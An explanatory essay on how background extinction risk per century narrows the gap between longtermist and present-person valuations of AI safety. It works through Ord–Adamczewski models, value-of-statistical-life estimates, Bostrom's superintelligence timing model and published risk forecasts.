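# How high background extinction risk narrows the gap between longtermist and present-person value of AI safety

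## Two ways to value a lower chance of AI catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys its potential. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to match and then exceed human abilities, and some researchers fear that during this period, called the AI transition, people could lose control of these systems and die out as a result. Safety measures, including technical research, outside testing, regulation and delay, aim to make that outcome less likely. Deciding how much to spend on them requires some idea of what a lower chance of catastrophe is worth, which depends heavily on whose lives are counted.

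Suppose a measure cuts the chance of AI-caused extinction this century by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%. About eight billion people are alive today, and a one-point cut in the chance that all of them die early averts about eighty million early deaths in expectation. This benefit to people who already exist is the measure's present-person value. A transport ministry uses the same reasoning to decide how much a crash barrier is worth.

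Longtermism holds, roughly, that the best thing people can do today is to benefit their far-future descendants. The longtermist value of the same measure therefore counts both present and future people. It includes the same eighty million lives, plus one hundredth of all the lives that would follow if humanity survives. The gap is longtermist value divided by present-person value, so a gap of 1 would mean that the two values are equal.

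Some philosophers would put the gap near 1 on ethical grounds alone, because they doubt that creating happy people makes the world better. The argument from background risk instead combines the longtermist view that future lives count in full with an estimate of how many of them a safety measure can be expected to save.

### Why longtermists expect a vast gap

Derek Parfit gave the classic statement of the longtermist view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the war that kills everyone was far greater. Survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, though it might take them centuries. In Thorstad's retelling in *High risk, low reward* (2023), a war that killed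 everyone would end art, science and philosophy, and a species that might have flourished for billions of years would die out early in its history.

Counting only present people cannot yield Parfit's verdict. With today's population, the last 1% adds eighty million deaths to nearly eight billion, so on this count extinction is only about 1% worse than the 99% war. Anyone who finds that difference absurdly small is giving weight to something beyond the people alive at the time.

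The weight depends on how large the future could be. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) collects the leading estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines one billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each, and he calls this conservative. Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, philosophers who defend longtermism, estimate 10<sup>14</sup> lives if humanity stays on Earth for a million years, 10<sup>27</sup> if it fills the solar system and 10<sup>36</sup> if it fills the Milky Way.

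With Bostrom's figure, the measure above gives one hundredth of 10<sup>16</sup> lives, or 10<sup>14</sup>, which is more than a million times the eighty million for people alive today. Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. If that is right, present people account for almost none of the total, and almost any sacrifice on their part would be worth making for a slightly safer AI transition.

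### How later risk shortens the future

The million-fold figure assumes that if humanity avoids an AI catastrophe this century, it will survive for a billion years. But engineered pandemics, wars or technologies not yet invented could cause human extinction in any later century. These risks reduce how much future humanity can expect to gain by avoiding an AI catastrophe.

Let *r* be the background risk, the chance per century of existential catastrophe from all sources in the centuries after the one in which the measure acts. The standard models treat every such catastrophe as extinction, with nothing of value after it. If *r* is the same in each century, the survival probability, or the chance of surviving *t* of these centuries, is (1 − *r*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The expected number of remaining centuries is the sum of these probabilities, since a century that humanity has a 64% chance of surviving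 counts as 0.64 of a century.

Suppose the measure succeeds and humanity gets through the present century. With a background risk of 20%, the expected centuries are

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 5

where the 1 is the present century itself. With a background risk of 0.1% they are

1 + 0.999 + 0.998 + 0.997 + … ≈ 1,000.

The general result is 1/*r*. Nearly everything in the comparison of the two valuations rests on this short formula.

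| Background risk per century | Chance of surviving 10 more centuries | Chance of surviving 100 more centuries | Expected centuries (1/*r*) | What remains of Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | about 2 in 10 billion | 5 | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 100 | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 1,000 | 10<sup>12</sup> |

The last column holds figures from Thorstad, who recalculated the published estimates with a constant risk in every century. Bostrom's ten million billion lives shrink to four billion at 20%, fewer than are alive today. (Thorstad gets four centuries' worth of lives at 20% where the formula gives five, because he also exposes the present century to the 20% risk. Five is the right number for a catastrophe that a measure has definitely averted.)

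Even the 0.1% row falls far short of the future Bostrom had in mind. For humanity to have just a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century must be no more than roughly two in a million. A tiny increase in the chance of reaching that future may therefore require an enormous reduction in the risk facing every later generation. People today have some influence over the dangers of this century and perhaps the next few, but it is hard to see what they could do about those of the year 500,000.

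### Where the argument comes from

The model goes back to an unpublished note by the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) that the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 is one in six. Sittler generalized the note's model in *The expected value of the long-term future* (2018). Bibliographies also list this manuscript as Adamczewski (2017), and later writers call the model the Ord–Adamczewski model.

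Sittler also describes the model people tend to use informally, which Ord called the trivial model. It multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by the chance of getting there. That chance depends on every danger along the way, but it is easy to count only this century's risk by mistake. The calculation of the million-fold gap above includes this mistake.

David Thorstad (2022) used the model in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* to argue that believing existential risk is very high weakens the case for the overwhelming importance of reducing it. *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published the revised paper, *High risk, low reward*, in 2023. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, has since extended the model to more realistic paths of risk over time.

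Ord concluded, as Sittler reports it, that no level of risk makes reducing it especially valuable. If the risk per century is high, little future remains to be saved, and if it is low, no measure can reduce it by much. This reasoning uses a single number for the current risk and the risk in every later century, but for AI there is good reason to treat them separately.

### Risk from AI and risk after AI

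AI safety measures reduce transition risk, the chance of existential catastrophe from AI during the AI transition. Background risk is the risk humanity faces from all sources in each century afterwards. Sittler separated the present century's risk, *r*<sub>1</sub>, from the background risk per century, *r*, and showed that each unit cut from *r*<sub>1</sub> adds 1/*r* expected centuries. This gain does not depend on the size of *r*<sub>1</sub>, but it shrinks as background risk rises, because the future that a measure saves is then shorter.

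In one imaginary world, AI has a 50% chance of ending humanity this century, and survivors face a background extinction risk of 0.1% per century. In another, AI has only a 2% chance of ending humanity, but survivors face a 20% risk in every later century. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point has the same present-person value in both worlds, an expected eighty million early deaths averted. Its longtermist value differs because survivors can expect to last a thousand centuries in the first world and five in the second. The cut therefore adds an expected 1,000 years to humanity's future in the first world and five years in the second. The ratio of longtermist to present-person value is two hundred times larger in the first world, where AI is the greater threat.

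So high estimates of AI risk don't by themselves imply a small gap. The figures that Thorstad's pessimists cite are about the near future. Ord's is one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100. *High risk, low reward* rounds these to 20% this century, and the constant-risk model then applies 20% to every later century. Ord attributes a large part of the danger to engineered pandemics and misaligned AI. If AI is a danger that humanity has to get through only once, his estimate is little help in judging the risk in 2300. If it is the first of many such dangers, his estimate may be a fair guide. People who agree about the danger of AI can therefore disagree by a factor of hundreds about how much averting it is worth to the longtermist.

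### What high background risk can and cannot do

High background risk narrows the gap but does not close it by itself. At a 20% extinction risk per century, the longtermist still counts an expected five centuries, while nearly everyone alive today will be dead within one. The ratio between the two values falls from the millions to something far smaller, but it stays above 1. It would stay somewhat above 1 even if humanity were certain to die out next century, because many people will be born this century.

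Five centuries may also be worth more than five times the present one. The formula 1/*r* counts centuries as if each were equal in value to the present. If later centuries hold more people, or better lives, the gap widens at the same level of risk. In Thorstad's recalculation, a Milky Way filled with people still holds 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> expected lives at 20% risk. This calculation is deliberately generous, since it spreads the population evenly over time, as though the galaxy were full from the start, which could not happen within five centuries. Still, the example shows that a short future has limited value only if population and welfare do not grow enormously.

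Thorstad's own conclusion is also weaker than the claim that the two valuations coincide. He argues against what he calls the astronomical value thesis, which holds that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. He allows that such work may be quite valuable, and that some of it may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today. His argument does little to challenge such measures.

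Advocates of reducing existential risk tend to stress how dangerous the world is, and sceptics tend to reply that the danger is exaggerated. Thorstad points out that, unless they say more, each side may be helping the other. Someone who believes that every century will be as dangerous as this one has reason to expect a short future, and so to put less value on the longtermist benefits of reducing risk, though the value to present people stays the same.

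### The main exception

The obvious way to argue for a higher value is to claim that the danger is temporary. In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many worlds that acquire the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to handle them. Some perish, and others "safely pass through the time of perils". Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives a short dangerous period. The risk per century after that period is the post-peril risk.

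If the hypothesis is true, we can infer almost nothing about the length of the future from today's high risk, and the gap widens again. In Sittler's example, risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and then drops permanently to 0.1%. Humanity has only about a one-in-three chance of reaching the safe period, but it can still expect about 350 more centuries, compared with nine if the risk stays at 10%.

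The dangerous period does have to be short. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a single life. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long and happy life ahead if they survive, should spend a great deal on getting through it. Someone who faces the same daily chance for a whole year will almost certainly die before it ends, and would do better to make their remaining days good.

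Thorstad considers several reasons why risk might fall and finds them too weak. But he sets aside the one most important for AI safety, which is that advanced AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the remaining dangers. He says this question is too large for a paper. In a version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022, he also rejects only arguments that do not appeal to AI. He therefore leaves open the possibility that a safe AI transition would bring lasting safety.

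The first step in measuring the gap is to estimate what survival is worth to people alive today, because the gap is a ratio and this is its denominator. The second is to estimate background risk. These two estimates are enough to calculate the gap if risk stays constant. The gap changes if risk falls after the AI transition, so the next step is to estimate how far and how soon risk might fall, and how likely that is. Because nobody knows which path risk will take, the last steps are to average over the possible paths and check whether the result would change a decision about spending or delay.

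## Estimate what survival is worth to people alive today

To calculate a safety measure's present-person value, we need to know how much people alive today would lose if humanity went extinct. This loss, the present stake, does not depend on any view about later centuries. We can measure it in years of life, but governments more often use money, starting from what people will pay for a slightly lower risk of dying.

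### Counting years of life

If the eight billion people alive today have 40 years left on average, they would lose 320 billion life-years to extinction. The value of a century, *v*, is 800 billion life-years, the total that a population of today's size would live in a hundred years, so the loss to present people would be 0.4*v*. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that to them, 0.004*v* or 3.2 billion life-years. This is equivalent to averting eighty million early deaths at 40 years each.

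The 40-year figure is a rounded assumption. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets it by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, subtracted a mean age of 38 from a life expectancy of 70.5, which left 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years for the 7.6 billion people then alive.

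Subtracting a person's age from life expectancy at birth tends to underestimate the years they have left, because life expectancy at birth includes people who die in childhood, and a 38-year-old has already survived those years. For a 75-year-old, this method gives a negative number. Life tables, which give the expected years remaining at each age, are more accurate. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use them in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* to estimate that a catastrophe in 2033 would put about 14.6 billion life-years at stake in the United States, or roughly 43 years for each of some 340 million Americans.

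So the stake is between a third of *v* and a little over 0.4*v*. Using 40 years instead of 32.5 changes the gap by less than a quarter, while background risk changes it by factors of hundreds.

Timing matters more. The 320 billion life-years are what people would lose if extinction came today. If it came in ten years, most people now alive would have lived through that decade anyway and some would have died, so the average loss would be nearer 30 years and the stake about 0.3*v*. Children born in the meantime would die too, but present-person value leaves them out. Lewis points out that anyone who counts only existing people therefore has a short horizon, and should care most about risks in the next few years. (Some philosophers count everyone who will exist whatever we do, so that a bomb with a thousand-year timer still does harm. Their version of the stake would not shrink in this way.)

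The 0.4*v* figure also gives every year of life the same weight, whether healthy or not. Lewis thinks adjusting for ill health would lower the total only modestly, since halving it would mean assuming the average survivor is about as badly off as someone with major depression or blindness. The total could fall by more if the catastrophe didn't kill everyone, and Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a hostile AI would. If many people survived a takeover, present people would lose fewer than 320 billion life-years, though the takeover might still destroy humanity's future.

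### What people pay to avoid a small risk

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $7 million. Economists estimate VSL by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at their choices, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation used a main figure of $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

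Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They leave out future generations because they want a case that a democratic government could act on. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and suppose the package lowers the chance of one this decade by 0.1 percentage points.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
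|---|---|---|
| Fall in each American's risk of death | 0.1 points × 5/9 | about 0.055 points |
| American deaths averted, in expectation | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at the lowest VSL | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years of discounting | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup> | $646 billion |
| Share for Americans alive in 2025 | $646 billion × 80% | $517 billion |

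The factor is 5/9 because a global catastrophe, by their definition, need not kill everyone. The world's population should stay below nine billion until 2035, so if at least five billion people die and everyone faces the same danger, each person's chance of dying is at least 5/9. For extinction the factor would be 1, and every figure below it in the table would be 1.8 times as large.

Discounting gives future benefits less weight because money not spent today could earn a return and because people prefer benefits sooner. At 7% a year, a benefit that arrives in ten years counts for about half its face value. Shulman and Thornley chose 7% because it is the highest rate that US regulators use. They also assumed that the government pays the whole cost at the start of the decade and that the benefit comes only at the end. The last row excludes Americans not yet born in 2025, who would account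 for about a fifth of the life-years saved.

They put the cost of the package below $400 billion, so it passes even on the last row. They think a cut of 0.5 points is the better estimate. With that cut, the Department of Transportation's main VSL and a 3% discount rate, the benefits to Americans come to about $8 trillion, over twenty times the cost.

Most of these inputs come from official figures or population data, but the 0.1-point cut in risk rests on a thought experiment. Imagine a large set of worlds that fit the evidence about our own. The paper claims that in at least one in a thousand of them, the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade. It calls this a low bar but admits that it doesn't defend the claim fully, for lack of space. The claim is fairly modest compared with the starting risk. Using Ord's estimates, the paper puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 17%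 or more over the next hundred years, which is about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The package would have to remove about a twentieth of that. But if it would cut the risk by only 0.07 points, then on the cautious inputs it costs slightly more than it is worth to Americans alive today.

The margin is also smaller if life-years replace the VSL. At $100,000 for a year of life, which is less than the $7 million VSL implies, Shulman and Thornley get a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost. Counting only the 80% that goes to living Americans reduces the benefit to about $330 billion, which is less than the cost. The benefit to present people would still exceed the cost by a wide margin if the package reduced risk by 0.5 points, their best estimate, but might not exceed it if the package only just met their minimum.

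The package's itemised costs come to about $320 billion, mostly for pandemic defence, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The 0.1-point figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the AI part. At the cautious values in the table, $10 billion pays for itself for living Americans if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by only about two in 100,000. All these estimates leave out the other 96% of the world's population, whose safety would also improve.

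### How much spending that would justify

Lewis estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing extinction risk. He assumed a 1% chance of extinction this century, spread evenly over the years, and a programme costing $1 billion a year that would reduce it to 0.99%. Each year of the programme would then save about 330,000 life-years in expectation. His model, which lets the inputs vary, gave a cost per life-year of between $1,500 and $26,000, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is higher than the roughly $3,000 given by dividing $1 billion by 330,000 because it includes cases where the money achieves little and each life-year saved is very expensive. He concluded that the programme would be less cost-effective than the best global health charities but more cost-effective than extra healthcare spending in rich countries.

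Commenters on Lewis's post thought his figures were too cautious. One assumed a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within fifty years, and that $1 billion of safety research would cut that risk by a hundredth, to 9.9%. The cost is then $125 per life saved, or about $3 per year of life if each person has 40 years left, which is about three thousand times cheaper than Lewis's mean. The two calculations assume nearly the same loss to people from extinction, so almost all of the difference comes from the size of the risk and how much a billion dollars would reduce it. Neither writer had measurements of either.

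In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output (GDP) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. AI may be at least as dangerous. A value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the US economy's annual output per person of $85,000.

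Few people could pay that at once, so Jones builds a model in which a typical person gives up some income each year for a decade to lower the chance of a single extinction event at the end of it. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar brings as much benefit in safety as it would have brought in consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this happens when

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

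Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. The value of life is what a person's remaining life is worth in years of average consumption, which is about 180 years for a life valued at $10 million. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so *s* is a little under 2% of income.

For his main estimate, Jones assumes a 1% risk if nobody acts, half of which money could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of that avoidable part. He also accounts for the fact that giving up income hurts more as people have less left. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When he drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the best level averaged above 8% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in most cases. Some draws justified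 no spending, chiefly those in which the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these results.

With GDP per person at $85,000, Jones's 15.8% of GDP is about $13,000 per American per year, while Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $120. The figures are compatible because Shulman and Thornley price a list of existing proposals, while Jones estimates the point at which more spending would stop being worthwhile. Jones's figure is much less certain, because it depends on what trillions of dollars of safety spending would achieve, and nobody has tried spending that much. His result that spending 1% of GDP is usually justified is easier to accept, as it holds for most of the combinations of assumptions he tried.

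### If AI could greatly lengthen lives

All these calculations assume that people will live about as long as they do now. Bostrom asks what happens if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could cure disease and reverse ageing. He counts only people alive today and compares their choice to that of a patient with a fatal heart condition deciding whether to risk surgery, because without superintelligence they will all die anyway, as 170,000 people do every day.

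Without superintelligence he gives people an average of 40 more years. With it, he assumes that everyone's risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stay there. That risk is about 0.07% a year, so the average remaining life would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch superintelligence now or never, and a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, then launching raises life expectancy when

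(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The threshold is much lower if AI does less for health. A gain of only 20 years, from 40 to 60, would justify a risk of up to a third.

In practice, developers can delay the launch while researchers make the system safer. Suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and that a year's delay gives each person about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. Under Bostrom's formula, it is then best to wait until the risk has fallen to about 19%. This takes a little over nine years from a starting risk of 50%, and about eight months from 20%. At 5% there is no reason to wait. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a system capable enough to launch exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to reach that point quickly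 and pause for some months or a few years before using the system widely.

If a successful AI transition gave eight billion people 1,400 years each, surviving it would be worth 11.2 trillion life-years to them, or 14*v* instead of 0.4*v*. Each percentage point off the transition risk would be worth 35 times as much to present people, which would also narrow the gap between longtermist and present-person value. Bostrom's assumption therefore makes safety work more valuable as well as making delay more harmful. Even a one-in-ten chance that a successful transition brings 1,400-year lives would raise the average to 176 years and the present stake to about 1.8*v*.

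The 97% threshold depends heavily on valuing a year of life a thousand years from now as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who care less about later years. Discounting future years at 3% a year, his formula makes 1,400 years worth about 33 years today and an ordinary 40-year expectancy worth about 18. The thirty-five-fold gain falls to less than twofold, and the highest risk worth taking in a now-or-never choice falls from 97% to about 44%. He also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, observing that few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. This again favours waiting longer.

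Jones (2025) finds a similar sensitivity in slides estimating the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting for AI that brings growth of 10% a year. The answer is 33% if extra consumption loses value slowly as a person grows richer, and 2% or less if it loses value faster. But if AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would be about 25% even in the second case. Longer life drives both Jones's and Bostrom's results, but Jones finds a high tolerance for risk with a far smaller gain in health than Bostrom assumes.

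### What critics dispute in Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, which counts only existing people, as the whole of ethics. Critics doubt that readers will keep this in mind. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the disclaimer a deniability clause and says Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish on this question first. The commenter habryka, discussing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, complains that the paper states some of its most striking lines, such as the comparison with surgery, without a reminder that they hold only on a person-affecting view.

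Counting existing people also doesn't ensure that their wishes are respected. Jan Kulveit argued on LessWrong that ordinary people want their children to flourish, the world to continue and life to remain understandable, and that a total of quality-adjusted years misses much of this. Bostrom had considered people's care for their relatives and thought that it roughly cancels out, since the young want their parents to live as much as the old want their grandchildren to, but this covers only relatives already born. Häggström suspects that most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with a 20% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, or even a 1% chance. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

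How much people care about humanity's survival for its own sake is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Another commenter cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. But habryka pointed out in a separate exchange with Bostrom that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. None of this evidence shows what risk people would accept for a much longer life, which is what Häggström's challenge is about.

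In the model, a failed launch is also worth zero, the same as death. The commenter cousin_it thought some failures would be worse, such as an AI that obeys a few powerful people and leaves everyone else in permanent servitude. Someone replied that masters have little use for servants once machines do all work better, and cousin_it answered that the powerful also enjoy dominance. Any chance of such an outcome would lower the acceptable risk, but Bostrom's formula doesn't include it.

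Finally, the comparison assumes that people have no other way to live much longer. Some commenters preferred to put the effort into freezing bodies for later revival, or into longevity medicine. Bostrom agreed that progress there would make it reasonable to wait longer for superintelligence. In an example from his paper, if age-related decline were about to fall by 90% within five years without superintelligence, a fifty-year delay for safety research would lead to no more deaths among people alive today than a delay of less than ten years does now.

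## Set the background risk

Forecasters rarely estimate background risk, *r*, directly. They estimate the risk between now and 2100, the risk from AI alone, or the chance of a disaster that most people would survive. Converting these figures to *r* takes arithmetic and judgement, and a mistake can make the expected future ten times too short or too long.

### What the published estimates measure

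Ord's total of one in six combines separate estimates for each danger over the next hundred years, including 1 in 10 for AI whose aims conflict with humanity's, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. He reviewed these estimates in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions are well below the worst projected path and the most extreme warming now looks less likely. Nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. For pandemics and AI he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new numbers, because he had mostly rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much.

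The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked subject experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to estimate the dangers up to 2100. *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023) gives the superforecasters' estimates, which were lower than the experts'. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. It collected its latest answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. Two other sources for 2026 are an average from the forecasting site Metaculus, cited in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), and an expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

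| Estimate | Date | What it covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference survey | 2008 | Human extinction by 2100, any cause | median 19% |
| Ord, *The Precipice* | 2020 | Existential catastrophe in the next 100 years, any cause | 1 in 6 (AI alone: 1 in 10) |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Death of 10% or more of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 9% |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | Population reduced to 5,000 or fewer, by 2100 | 1% |
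| AI Impacts | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, caused by AI; no end date | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Ord's revision | February 2024 | Same as his 2020 figures | climate down, nuclear up, pandemics and AI unclear |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Same as in 2023 | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | mean 5% (about 3 points from AI) |
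| Forecasting Research Institute panel | May–June 2026 | Death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, if AI progresses rapidly | 15% from any cause, 10% from AI |

None of these is an estimate of *r*. They are also opinions about events that have never happened, and they depend heavily on who answers. AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to nearly 20,000 addresses and heard back from about a tenth, and Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before it began, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most.

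### One century's risk is not a rate

An estimate of one in six by 2100 is easily misread as one in six every century. Thorstad opened his 2022 forum post by saying that many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, believe existential risk per century is very high, citing Ord and the 2008 survey. A commenter objected that both figures cover only the years to 2100, and doubted that the people who gave them expected the average century to be as dangerous.

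Thorstad conceded that his wording was somewhat misleading. His first draft had defined pessimism as a view about this century alone, but he had to repeat the assumption of constant risk so often that the prose became clunky and the ending lost its surprise. Readers complained about both versions. The commenter suggested presenting a risk that stays high as a hypothesis, without attributing it to Ord or anyone else. Thorstad also agreed that many pessimists expect the danger to pass, and said one lesson of his paper was that they probably should expect this.

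Another commenter pointed out that Ord gives humanity a 50% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If the chance of getting through the next hundred years is 5/6, the chance of surviving everything afterwards must be 0.5 ÷ (5/6), or 60%, which leaves a 40% risk across all later centuries combined. A risk of one in six per century would reach 40% in less than three centuries. No constant rate above zero fits Ord's view, because any such rate makes extinction practically certain eventually.

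Commenters on Thorstad's post discussed whether high extinction risk this century implies high risk in the distant future. One noted that our species has existed for about 300,000 years, and that if the risk had been even 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in ten trillion. So if risk is high now, it must have risen recently, and it may either stay high or fall again. The commenter thought neither much more likely. Someone replied that this depends on how one expects risk to change, and that if it changes rarely and suddenly, it will probably stay high for a long time. The reply added that the danger comes from technology, so guessing without looking closely at technology is of little use. The historical record shows that natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes contribute very little. If *r* is more than a small fraction of 1%, the excess must come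 from things people make.

### Take the AI transition out

An AI safety measure targets transition risk. If the background risk *r* also includes that risk, the calculation counts it again in every later century, as though humanity had to go through the AI transition each time.

With Ord's figures it is easy to take out. If the risks are independent, the chance of surviving all of them, 5/6, is the chance of surviving AI, 9/10, multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else. The risk from everything else is therefore

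1 − (5/6) ÷ (9/10) ≈ 7.4%

If this figure applied to every later century, humanity could expect to survive about 13.5 more centuries, rather than the six implied by a one-in-six risk. That would more than double the longtermist value of the same safety measure.

The 7.4% is imprecise because it is calculated from two rounded numbers. If Ord's unrounded figure for AI were 1 in 8, the background risk would be 4.8% and the expected future would be 21 centuries. The 7.4% also applies to the next hundred years, with today's arsenals and laboratories. About half of it comes from pandemics, and Ord worries that language models will make it easier to engineer a deadly pathogen.

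The argument for taking AI out of the background risk is that the danger may come only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, contrasts this kind of danger with asteroids and nuclear war, where the chance of disaster grows with the time people are exposed. It also notes that some suspected risks may not exist. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence kills everyone who builds it and a 90% chance that it is harmless. If people build it and survive, they know it is harmless. The total risk stays at 10% however many centuries follow, whereas a new 10% risk each century would add up to 65% over ten centuries.

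But according to the same reply, some of the risk from AI could persist after the transition unless one benign system gains a permanent advantage over its rivals. If a third of Ord's AI risk recurred in each later century, *r* would be about 10.5% and the expected future about 9.5 centuries.

AI risk is also not always easy to separate from other risks. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert attributed two-thirds of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if it progresses rapidly, and about 30% if it progresses slowly. Some panellists found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without AI, because they thought it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster. The risk of a pandemic designed with AI's help belongs in *r* if people could do the same in any later century, even though a survey might record it as an AI risk.

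### Count only what ends the future

The standard models assume that nothing of value follows a catastrophe, so *r* should include only events from which humanity never recovers. Many of the best-known estimates are for much smaller disasters. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 9% chance to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity and a 1% chance to extinction. Setting *r* to 9% gives an expected future of 11 centuries, compared with 100 centuries at 1%.

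The Forecasting Research Institute's 15% also refers to the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which could leave over seven billion people alive. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts convened by MIT researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000), more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Writers on existential risk also cite the astronomer Martin Rees, who put the chance of civilisational collapse by 2100 at 50%, but civilisation could collapse without everyone dying. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, he knew of no established scientific way for an all-out nuclear war, with the weapons that then existed, to cause human extinction.

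Disasters that some people survive count towards present-person value because they kill people alive today, and they may leave later centuries poorer or less populated. But the formula 1/*r* assumes that a disaster ends the future, which could continue for a very long time if there are survivors.

Counting only extinction can make *r* too low. The AI Impacts question also includes permanent and severe disempowerment. If AI systems took control permanently but left people alive, a longtermist would count that as a loss almost as great as extinction. Thorstad omits such outcomes from his models, partly because they are complicated to represent and partly because the estimates he examines also omit them. His results are therefore safest to read as results about extinction.

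### Convert between years and centuries

Economists usually state extinction risk per year. They use it to discount the future, because nobody may be alive to enjoy later benefits. The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, a 2006 report for the British government, put the risk at 0.1% a year. To convert a yearly risk *a* to a century, work out the chance of surviving a hundred years in a row and subtract it from 1:

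*r* = 1 − (1 − *a*)<sup>100</sup> = 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup> ≈ 9.5%

Adding up a hundred yearly risks of 0.1% would give 10%. Adding is close enough when the risk is small but badly wrong when it is large.

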